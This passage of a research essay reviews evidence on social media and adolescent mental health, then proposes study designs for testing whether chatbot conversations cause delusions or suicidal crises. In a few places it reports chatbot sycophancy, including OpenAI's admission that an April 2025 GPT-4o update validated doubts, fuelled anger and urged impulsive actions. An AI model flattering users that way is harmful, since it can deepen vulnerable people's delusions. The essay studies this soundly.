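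The records could not show how much of this material other depressed girls her age were looking at, or whether her depression came before the viewing. Depression can lead a girl to such posts, which can then deepen it. But Walker found that the platforms had selected some of the material and provided it without her asking. That finding does not depend on her state of mind. A company's records can distinguish a search from a recommendation, much as a chat log can show who first brought up an idea.

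The inquest took place almost five years after her death, and obtaining data from the companies was one of the obstacles. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 now allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to demand information about a dead child's use of a platform when a coroner asks for it.

### Small averages

While lawyers and journalists studied individual accounts, psychologists analysed large surveys. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) used data on 355,358 adolescents. Results can depend on which questions count as measuring well-being and which other factors researchers adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways. Technology use was linked to lower well-being but explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. In one of the datasets, wearing glasses had a more negative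 link with well-being than technology use did.

Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues objected that this average combined social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. They also thought some of the adjustments removed part of the effect. For example, if social media damages a girl's relationship with her parents, comparing only girls who get on equally well with their parents will hide that damage. In *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls* (2022), they found correlations of around 0.2 between girls' social media use and poor mental health.

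Explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.06, so the difference between 0.4% and 0.2 is smaller than it appears in the argument. Suppose we split girls into two equal halves by social media use, and again by mental health. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 puts 56% of the heavier users in the half with worse mental health, and 0.06 puts 52% there. Neither correlation shows whether heavier use worsens mental health or worse mental health leads to heavier use.

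Facebook's own history provided a better test. It opened at Harvard in 2004 and then spread from college to college, and at first only students with an eligible college email address could join. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the opening dates at 775 colleges with surveys of students' health. They could then calculate:

effect = change at colleges that got Facebook − change at colleges still waiting for it

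Students could not choose when Facebook reached their college, and the study compared all students, including those who never joined. This avoids much of the problem of lonely people choosing to use a platform more. Facebook reached some of the most selective colleges first, but that would bias the result only if mental health was already changing differently there. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The evidence suggested that students comparing themselves unfavourably with others was a likely reason.

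The other strong evidence comes from studies that paid people to stop using social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and their colleagues ran two, the second much larger than the first. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users agreed to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 US election, some for six weeks and the rest for one week.

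| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Colleges with and without Facebook | 0.085 SD worse mental health |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Four weeks without Facebook | 0.09 SD higher well-being |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks without Facebook instead of one | 0.060 SD better emotional state |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | Six weeks without Instagram instead of one | 0.041 SD better emotional state |

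These studies used different methods in different years, and all found a small average harm. I find their agreement more convincing than any single study. The effects are also close in size to the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness among people who gave up ChatGPT and other AI assistants for two weeks.

Haidt replies that some experiments last only a few days, so they may measure withdrawal rather than recovery. This is a reasonable criticism of short trials but a weaker one of a six-week trial. He also argues that a teenager who quits alone may be left out because their friends are still on Instagram, so only an entire school or town giving up social media would show the full benefit. The college study comes closer to such a test, because whole campuses got Facebook together. Its estimate is somewhat larger than those of the 2025 experiments but no larger than that of the 2020 one, so it provides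 little evidence that the group effect is big. It also covers Facebook before smartphones and algorithmic feeds.

In a 2024 review for Nature of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Candice Odgers argued that he had mistaken correlation for cause, and that young people who already have problems may use social media more. The college study and the experiments cannot settle that dispute for teenagers, because they covered college students and adults.

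### Different effects on different teenagers

An average can also combine people whom social media helps with people whom it harms. Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues (2021) looked for this in *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Self-Esteem* by sending 300 Dutch adolescents 126 short questionnaires each, several a day. With the 21,970 answers they received, they could compare how each teenager responded at different moments.

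Recent social media use had little or no link with self-esteem for 88% of the participants, a negative link for 8% and a positive link for 4%. These proportions depend on which outcome is measured. In an earlier study of 63 adolescents, Beyens and colleagues found that 46% felt better after passively using social media and 10% felt worse.

This approach is useful for donated logs because it allows for people reacting differently. But it requires repeated measurements of how people feel, and it works better for groups than for individuals. The 300 teenagers gave about 73 answers each, so a simple correlation for one person has a standard error of about 0.12 (1 ÷ √73), while the researchers counted anything beyond 0.10 as more than a very small effect. They made the estimates more stable by using a statistical model that drew on data from the other teenagers, but it would still be unwise to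 tell a particular girl that she belonged to the 8%. The teenagers' use was also not assigned at random, so a quarrel at school could have led one of them to use Instagram and also lowered her self-esteem.

### What the juries decided

A 2026 trial brought together evidence from individuals and from populations. In March, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her problems, the same test that applies in many of the chatbot lawsuits. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and ten did (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*, 2026).

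K.G.M. testified that she compared herself with others, withdrew from her family and ran to the school bathroom to check her likes. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents, including one on bringing in "tweens" as a way to win teenagers. The companies pointed to medical records describing abuse at home, and to her therapist, who had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube produced usage data that put her average viewing of Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, at about a minute a day. Press accounts disagree on whether she started using Instagram at nine or eleven.

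The lack of any mention of Instagram in the therapist's notes is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a therapist who doesn't ask about Instagram will not write about it. The Danish and American hospital searches for chatbot cases had the same weakness. The figure of one minute a day is stronger evidence, but it covers only one feature, which launched in 2020, when she was already a teenager.

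Section 230, a provision of US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The judge therefore told jurors to disregard the content K.G.M. had seen and consider only design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, so a complete record of her feed would have been largely irrelevant.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the verdict in June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features had caused the harm regardless of content. A judge can uphold a jury's verdict without agreeing with it, as long as the evidence could support it. Both companies filed appeals in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

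No other young person's case had reached a verdict in the Los Angeles litigation by early November. The next two teenagers chosen for trials settled or dropped their claims (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Jury selection for a second trial, with two more plaintiffs, began in late October, but Meta settled with both of them, and then Snap, the last defendant, did too (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). So thousands of lawsuits have produced one verdict about one person, whose case was chosen as a test, and we can't infer from it how many of the others are justified.

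### From a survey to a court finding

A New Mexico jury also ruled against Meta in March and ordered it to pay $375 million. According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury had to count the people under 18 who used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. It counted 75,000 and awarded $5,000 for each. By Meta's own data, about 180,000 people aged 13 to 17 used Instagram in the state in an average month, so the jury evidently thought a large share of them would have made a different choice. Huamani and Ortutay describe the verdict as a decision that the company harms children's mental health, but the jury's count is of people the company misled and doesn't measure how many fell ill.

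Harm was the subject of a second phase in May, before a judge without a jury. One of the state's experts, Zachary Ward, used a 2023 survey of the state's students and earlier studies to estimate that 26% of young people with symptoms of depression would not have had them without social media. Estimates like this are called attributable fractions. The basic formula is:

attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p × (RR − 1)]

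Here p is the share of young people exposed, and RR is the relative risk. According to the judgment, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression. If half of all students used it that much, the formula would give 15%. The formula gives 26% only if every student used it that much, so Ward must have drawn on other comparisons.

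The formula treats the whole relative risk as an effect of social media. Ward adjusted for the other factors in the survey, but the students reported their mood and their social media use at the same time, and sadness can lead to more social media use. The experiments give some reason to suspect that the estimate is too high. Suppose 30% of teenagers have symptoms of depression. Removing 26% of those cases would lower the share to 22%. If mental health is normally distributed, that drop requires an average improvement of about 0.24 SD, four times the effect of giving up Facebook in the 2025 experiment and six times that of giving up Instagram. Several years of use in adolescence may well do more damage than six weeks away can undo in an adult, but a gap this large still needs an explanation.

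Meta's experts told the court that studies had not definitively established that social media harms mental health. Twenge, who had also taken part in the academic dispute, testified for the state that social media was a substantial contributing factor. The judge found the defence's approach too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together. He concluded that Meta's platforms were a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis, and said such harm was highly probable even without the percentages. The legal test he consulted requires a significant link to the harm.

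A court has to set a specific amount even when research supports only a range. The judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million for treatment and prevention. The sum is based on Meta's market share, because other platforms had also contributed, and covers five years of costs instead of the 15 the state had asked for (PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*).

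A larger case, involving 29 states, ended without any finding. Meta agreed in August, during the second week of the trial, to pay at least $12.1 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if its competitors adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. News From The States reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

### Who controls the data

The trials made public some internal Meta data of a kind that outside researchers had wanted for years. An August 2022 presentation put the share of weekly teenage Instagram users who showed behaviour associated with problematic use at 18.3%. It also included a figure of 7.4% for late-night use that probably displaced sleep. In New Mexico, the 1% of teenagers who spent the most time on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day. Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* describes an internal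 exchange about the people, apparently about a million, who spent more than 30 hours a week on Instagram. A researcher called it a judgment call whether the group was big enough to act on.

But lawyers chose these exhibits to win a case, so they are a selected sample too. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert for the state, testified that Meta's regular public reports measured how well the company detected problems rather than how common the problems were. OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis also depend on what its own systems can detect.

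Voluntary cooperation between Meta and academics has had mixed results. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that data Facebook gave researchers did not match figures it had published. The company had mistakenly left out about half of its American users, and researchers had already spent many months working with the data. The 2025 deactivation experiments were possible at that scale only because Meta helped recruit people through its apps. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". He considered the research sound but did not recommend the arrangement as a model.

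The European Union has since tried to give researchers a right to platform data. Under its Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from very large platforms to study certain risks to society. Other researchers can still fall back on donated data, which contains only what the company includes in the export.

### What a chat log adds

An Instagram export contains what a person posted, liked and wrote, but usually no complete record of what the feed showed them, so any harmful exposure is largely missing. A chatbot log contains both sides of the conversation, so researchers can measure exposure to particular kinds of reply as well as minutes of use.

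Researchers can also recreate part of the exposure more easily with chatbots than with social media. They can replay donated conversations to other chatbots, an imperfect method, but social media researchers have had nothing as good. Nobody can rebuild a teenager's Instagram feed from 2017, because it depended on what thousands of other people had posted that day.

The chatbot's words in a chat log also come from the company's own model, which makes responsibility easier to trace, and lawyers suing over chatbots have a stronger argument than those suing Meta for showing a jury the content itself. Consent is simpler too, because a chat log usually has one human author, whereas a donated Instagram conversation includes messages from a friend who may not have agreed to share them. The chatbot user may still have written a great deal about other people.

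Haidt's argument about groups probably matters less for chatbots, because quitting ChatGPT doesn't cut a person off from friends the way quitting Instagram does. Trials that ask individuals to stop using a chatbot may therefore capture more of its effect than similar trials did for Facebook. But ChatGPT became available across most of the world at about the same time, so researchers have no equivalent of Facebook's college-by-college rollout to study.

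Having both sides of a conversation doesn't help with selection bias, though. Mozilla had records of videos that people had not reported, but an appeal for harmful chatbot experiences collects no comparable records of unreported conversations.

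## Which study designs would let donated logs test for cause?

Ordinary conversations are not hard to collect. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, recruited through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. Its survey covered age, gender and country, but not harm. With logs like these and logs from harmed users, researchers could run a case-control study, which compares people who have a condition (cases) with people who don't (controls) to see whether some earlier exposure was more common among the cases.

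### Harmed and unharmed donors

The closest existing study is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), which collected the chats of 766 people who also filled in a depression questionnaire. ChatGPT agreed uncritically somewhat more with the 195 people who scored at or above the cut-off for moderate symptoms than with the 571 below it (average agreement scores of 1.58 and 1.42). But the difference did not hold up once the researchers adjusted for topic, model, date and the participants' characteristics. The more depressed group talked more about mental health and relationships, and ChatGPT's replies seem to vary more with the subject than with the person. The researchers could not have found this out from the more depressed group's logs alone.

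The study can't show whether ChatGPT affected anyone's depression. The questionnaire covers only the previous two weeks, while the chats go back further, and nobody validated the language model's labels.

To study delusional spirals, researchers would need to compare affected users with unharmed users of similar age, psychiatric history and amount of use. But if they matched users on amount of use, they could not test whether heavy use is harmful. If flattery harms people by keeping them chatting, matching on use would also hide part of that harm.

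Researchers should also count only the replies that came before a user's first delusional message, since a chatbot may flatter a man because he already believes he is a prophet. They could cut each control's chat history at the same point. Cutting the logs short also helps keep annotators from knowing which users came to harm, because the later messages would reveal it.

Suppose a study of 100 cases and 100 controls produced these invented numbers:

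| | Mostly flattering replies | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 60 | 40 |
| Controls | 30 | 70 |

The odds of having had flattering replies are 60 to 40 among the cases and 30 to 70 among the controls. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) = 3.5

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 6.3. With matched pairs, the calculation uses only the pairs in which one person had flattering replies and the other did not. When a harm is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. As long as the controls resemble the users the cases came from, researchers could therefore estimate how much flattery multiplies the risk without counting every unharmed user, but they still wouldn't know how large the risk is.

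Unequal willingness to donate could produce exactly the same numbers even if flattery made no difference.

| | People | Share who donate | Donated logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed, flattering replies | 120 | 1 in 2 | 60 |
| Harmed, other replies | 280 | 1 in 7 | 40 |
| Unharmed, flattering replies | 300 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| Unharmed, other replies | 700 | 1 in 10 | 70 |

Here 30% of the harmed people and 30% of the unharmed people received flattering replies, so the true odds ratio is 1. The donated logs give 3.5 because harmed people whose chatbot flattered them are more likely to blame it and donate their logs.

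The bias can also hide a real effect. Harmed users with flattering chatbots may be more likely to still believe the chatbot, and so less likely to donate their logs. If they donated only two-sevenths as often as other harmed users, a true odds ratio of 3.5 would appear as 1 in the donated logs.

Selective donation biases the odds ratio only if flattery changes people's willingness to donate by a different factor in the harmed and unharmed groups. Harmed people can therefore be more willing to donate overall without biasing the result. Recruiting cases from psychiatric clinics would help, because clinics see patients regardless of what the patients blame for their illness.

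Controls may be harder to persuade than affected users. In the earlier survey, 21% of the Character.AI users donated their chats for $20. At that rate, researchers might have to ask nearly 500 people to get 100 controls. Each control would be giving up months of private conversation, which may include details of a wife's illness or a colleague's affair, for a small payment.

### Comparing people with themselves

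Researchers can avoid recruiting controls by comparing each harmed person with themselves at an earlier time. Maclure developed this method, the case-crossover study, in 1991, according to *Do case‐only designs yield consistent results across design and different databases?* *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hong Kong study of heart attacks and the antibiotic clarithromycin. The researchers checked whether patients were more likely to have taken the drug in the 14 days before their heart attack than in 100 earlier 14-day periods.

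With donated logs, the exposure could be chatting after midnight. In this invented example, researchers study 100 donors who became delusional. For each donor, they compare the week before the delusions began with a week two months earlier.

| | Late chats in the earlier week | No late chats in the earlier week |
|---|---|---|
| **Late chats in the week before onset** | 30 | 40 |
| **No late chats in the week before onset** | 10 | 20 |

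The odds ratio uses only the 50 people who had late chats in one period but not the other. Forty had them just before onset but not earlier, and ten had the reverse, so the odds ratio is 40 ÷ 10, or 4.

Genes, childhood, personality and long-standing illness can't explain this result, even if nobody measured them, because they were the same in both weeks. Anything that changed between the two weeks still can, such as a breakup, a new drug or an approaching manic episode. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, as López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. A case-crossover study of such patients would find a strong association between showers and mania, even though the showers don't cause the mania.

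One remedy is to leave out the days just before onset, but this works only if the illness began during those days. A mania that had been building for two months would also affect the earlier week. A better remedy is to compare chatting with something else the person did at night. If texting and watching videos increased just as much, oncoming illness is the more likely explanation for the increase in chatting. Clinicians could also establish when the other changes began. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends that they check whether a patient's chatbot use clusters around insomnia, intoxication or acute stress.

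Chatbot use has also been growing for almost everyone, so people tend to chat more in the later week whether or not they fall ill. A case-time-control study corrects for this by measuring the change in unharmed people over the same weeks. If 24 of them chatted only in the later week and 12 only in the earlier one, the trend alone gives an odds ratio of 2. Dividing the harmed group's odds ratio of 4 by this leaves 2. The correction assumes that use would have grown equally in both groups, which is doubtful if the harmed people were already becoming ill.

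All these comparisons need a date of onset, which delusions seldom have. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, advises against such designs for long-term exposures and for outcomes that develop slowly. The designs would better suit a suicide attempt or an emergency admission, although a delusion may be weeks old by then.

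The self-controlled case series starts from the exposure instead. Its inventors wanted to study side effects of vaccines, and the idea is to see whether harm occurs more often in a set period after exposure than at other times. For example, researchers might follow 60 people who went to hospital during a given year, all of whom had switched on ChatGPT's memory at some point. If 18 of the admissions fell within eight weeks of that switch and 42 in the other 44 weeks, then:

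rate ratio = (18 ÷ 8) ÷ (42 ÷ 44) ≈ 2.4

This method requires that the harm doesn't affect later exposure, but a patient who becomes psychotic may delete the app or have a care plan that forbids ChatGPT. Death ends the observation, so Bots and colleagues consider the case-crossover design, which uses only earlier periods, more suitable for outcomes that are often fatal. They also warn that the study will exaggerate the link if people are more likely to record harm that closely follows an exposure. For example, someone who fell ill a week after switching on memory may be more likely to blame it and donate their logs than someone who fell ill ten months later.

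Donors in these studies have to share dated logs from ordinary weeks as well as bad ones. To protect them, researchers can shift all of one person's dates by the same random number of days. The intervals stay correct, so the comparisons still work. But nobody could tell which version of ChatGPT a person was using, so researchers would lose the chance to use version changes as another test for cause.

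### When OpenAI changed the model

OpenAI's timing of ChatGPT updates does not depend on a person's sleep or mood, so several updates could serve as natural experiments. These are events outside researchers' control that change people's exposure much as an experiment would.

| Date | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Memory across conversations |
| 25 April 2025 | More sycophantic version of GPT-4o |
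| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts to withdraw that version |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 arrives and GPT-4o disappears, but returns after protests |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the April update to ChatGPT validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Suppose psychiatric emergencies had risen among ChatGPT users within days of the update and fallen after OpenAI withdrew it, but had stayed level among users of other chatbots. That would be strong evidence that the update had caused harm, because neither the users' histories nor the gradual growth of chatbot use could easily explain the pattern.

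The update was too brief for such a pattern to be visible in the reports collected so far. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. At the background rate used earlier, about 360 of them would develop a psychotic disorder each day. If the update raised that number by 10% for four days, it would cause about 150 extra cases worldwide. The 86 dated reports in Morrin and colleagues' collection give only the month and year of onset. Since memory arrived in the same month as the update, even a clear rise in May could be due to either change, or both.

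The final withdrawal of GPT-4o, by contrast, was permanent but affected few people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. If that was about 900,000 people, we would expect 20 of them to develop a psychotic disorder each month. That number would vary by four or five through chance alone, enough to hide a drop of a fifth.

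Exposure also did not stop completely. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to outside developers (OpenAI, 2026), and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who made their own replacements. Losing a companion is also upsetting, so emergencies might rise for a while even if the model had been harming its users.

August 2025 looks more promising. Everyone lost GPT-4o at once, but only paying subscribers got it back, so researchers could compare how the rate of emergencies changed among paying and non-paying users. The two groups surely differ, but differences that stay constant wouldn't affect this comparison. The contrast between the models may be too small to show an effect, though. In tests of the chat interface, Kirgis found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour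 per turn.

Publicity is the main rival explanation for any sudden change in reported cases. A front-page story can double the number of reports in a week without anyone new falling ill. The Human Line Project opened its web form on the day GPT-5 came out, so any comparison of its reports before and after that release has to rely on the dates people remember. To avoid these problems, researchers could count all first admissions for psychosis by date, whether or not the notes mention a chatbot. However, many of those patients will never have used one, which dilutes any effect.

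An interrupted time series is the usual way to analyse such dates. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applies it to posts in a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, before and after the release of GPT-5. The model has this form:

expected level = a + b × day + c × after + d × days since the release

Here "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, and "days since the release" stays at 0 until it happens. The old trend is b, the immediate jump is c, and the change in the trend is d. The study measured the mood and topics of the posts, which are a poor guide to illness because someone in hospital may not post at all.

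Adding a comparison group helps rule out events that affect everyone, but the result may depend on which group researchers choose. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares how the social media language of AI companion users and three control groups changed over time. The companion users' emotional language increased significantly relative to one control group but not the other two.

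Logs from ordinary users could support a modest test now. The 1,252 histories from Clickworker run from each person's first chat to February 2026, so many should cover the April 2025 update. If the dates survived de-identification, researchers could check whether these people wrote more delusional or suicidal messages during the update than in the weeks around it. OpenAI could run a far better test by giving each new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of users a few weeks before the rest and comparing signs of crisis in the two halves.

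### Following people from the start

In a prospective cohort study, researchers enrol people before anything has gone wrong, collect their logs over time and regularly assess their mental health. The logs would then include people who stay well, clinicians would record when symptoms appeared, and nobody would decide to donate because of what happened later.

UCSF and Stanford have begun a study that uses part of this design. According to *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* in the autumn 2026 issue of UCSF Magazine, Sarma's group is inviting patients at the university's psychiatric clinics to send in their chat logs, which it will compare with what it knows about their mental health. The clinical records could show whether the insomnia or the first symptoms came before the heavy use. But everyone in the study is already a patient, so it can reveal little about whether chatbots make healthy people ill.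 Sarma also hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict a crisis, which could be useful for prevention even if they don't cause the crisis.

By the earlier calculation, a cohort drawn from the general public would need 88,000 people per group to detect a doubled risk over one year. Researchers could instead enrol people at high risk of psychosis. In a hypothetical group where 10% would normally become psychotic within a year and some kind of chatbot use doubled that to 20%, the same formula gives about 235 people per group. Adjusting for sleep, drugs and other confounders would require more, but a study of that size is realistic. Its result might not apply to people at low risk.

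Researchers who read the logs during the study have to step in if they see that a participant is planning suicide, which changes the outcome they are trying to measure. If they wait until the end to read the logs, they may discover the danger too late. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids putting participants through experimental crises by using donated histories to construct simulated users. Because simulated users can't fall ill, this design can't test whether a chatbot causes illness.

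People should consent while they are well, and researchers should ask them again after an episode, because someone who is manic may agree to things they later regret.

Strong privacy measures can make a cohort study impossible. According to the consent form quoted in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the researchers could not delete a donated history later because they would keep no link between the history and the person. Without that link, nobody can add a diagnosis a year later either. Morrin and colleagues received no contact details for the people in their reports, so they can't ask them about sleep or drugs. A cohort study has to keep the link, preferably by having a separate organization hold the key.

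*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026) reports that in a study of young people's private messages, no researcher looked at the donated messages at any stage, partly to protect friends who had written some of them but never joined the study. A chatbot log raises a similar problem when a user pastes in his sister's texts. But if nobody is allowed to read the messages, researchers can't tell whether the software analyzing them confused role-play with delusion.

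Removing names is not enough to make a long log anonymous. *Remembering Is Not Enough* warns that the context in long histories may still identify people. Even without his name, readers could recognize Allan Brooks as the Canadian recruiter who warned officials that he could break the world's encryption. He chose to speak publicly, but other donors may not want their relatives or employers to recognize them.

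### Reporting systems and company records

Governments could collect reports of chatbot harm as they do for medicines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a "critical first step" towards judging the costs and benefits of AI regulation. The report's models include the American systems for reporting side effects of drugs and vaccines, and a confidential reporting system for aviation safety. The nearest equivalent for delusional spirals is still the Human Line Project, which had almost 450 accounts by June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*.

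Analysts of drug reports often have no count of users, so they compare reports with each other. Suppose 850 people report problems with one chatbot, 150 of them delusions, and 200 people report problems with all others, 30 of them delusions. The reporting odds ratio is:

(150 ÷ 700) ÷ (30 ÷ 170) ≈ 1.2

If newspaper stories about the first chatbot then prompt another 150 people to report delusions, the ratio doubles to 2.4 even though the chatbot's users are no sicker than before. *PFed-Signal* (2025) points out that the ratio also becomes too high if people don't report a product's other side effects, or those of other products, because the comparison figures shrink.

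Such systems work poorly for mental illness. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* concludes that American drug monitoring systematically misses effects that are subjective, delayed, stigmatized or hard to distinguish from the illness being treated. AI-associated delusions can be all of these. A reporting system could still give an early warning, for example after an update.

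California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, already requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, while New York's similar law lacks some of California's requirements, Mills Rodrigo writes. Company reports don't depend on whether users blame the chatbot. But if a company gets better at recognizing suicidal users, the number it reports will rise even if no more users are suicidal.

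The strongest design without random assignment would combine hospital and company data. Hospitals would ask patients with a first psychosis or a suicide attempt for permission to obtain their chats from the company. The company would supply the patients' complete logs, including any chats they had left out of an export, and the logs of randomly chosen users matched for age and amount of use. Software and a few approved readers would label all the logs in a secure environment, without information about whose they were. Only the totals would leave that environment.

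If researchers could use randomly selected controls' chats without asking each person, the controls' willingness to donate would not affect the result. But using people's chats without their consent is the hardest part of the design to justify. If researchers asked first, many controls would refuse, and some of the selection bias would return. Patients can refuse too, and some will be too ill to decide. For patients who have died, someone would have to decide whether the family may consent on their behalf.

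Moore and colleagues want companies to share their data and to publish the results of safety experiments, whatever those results are. Companies would need to make both commitments before a study like this began, so that they could not withdraw their data after seeing an unfavorable odds ratio.
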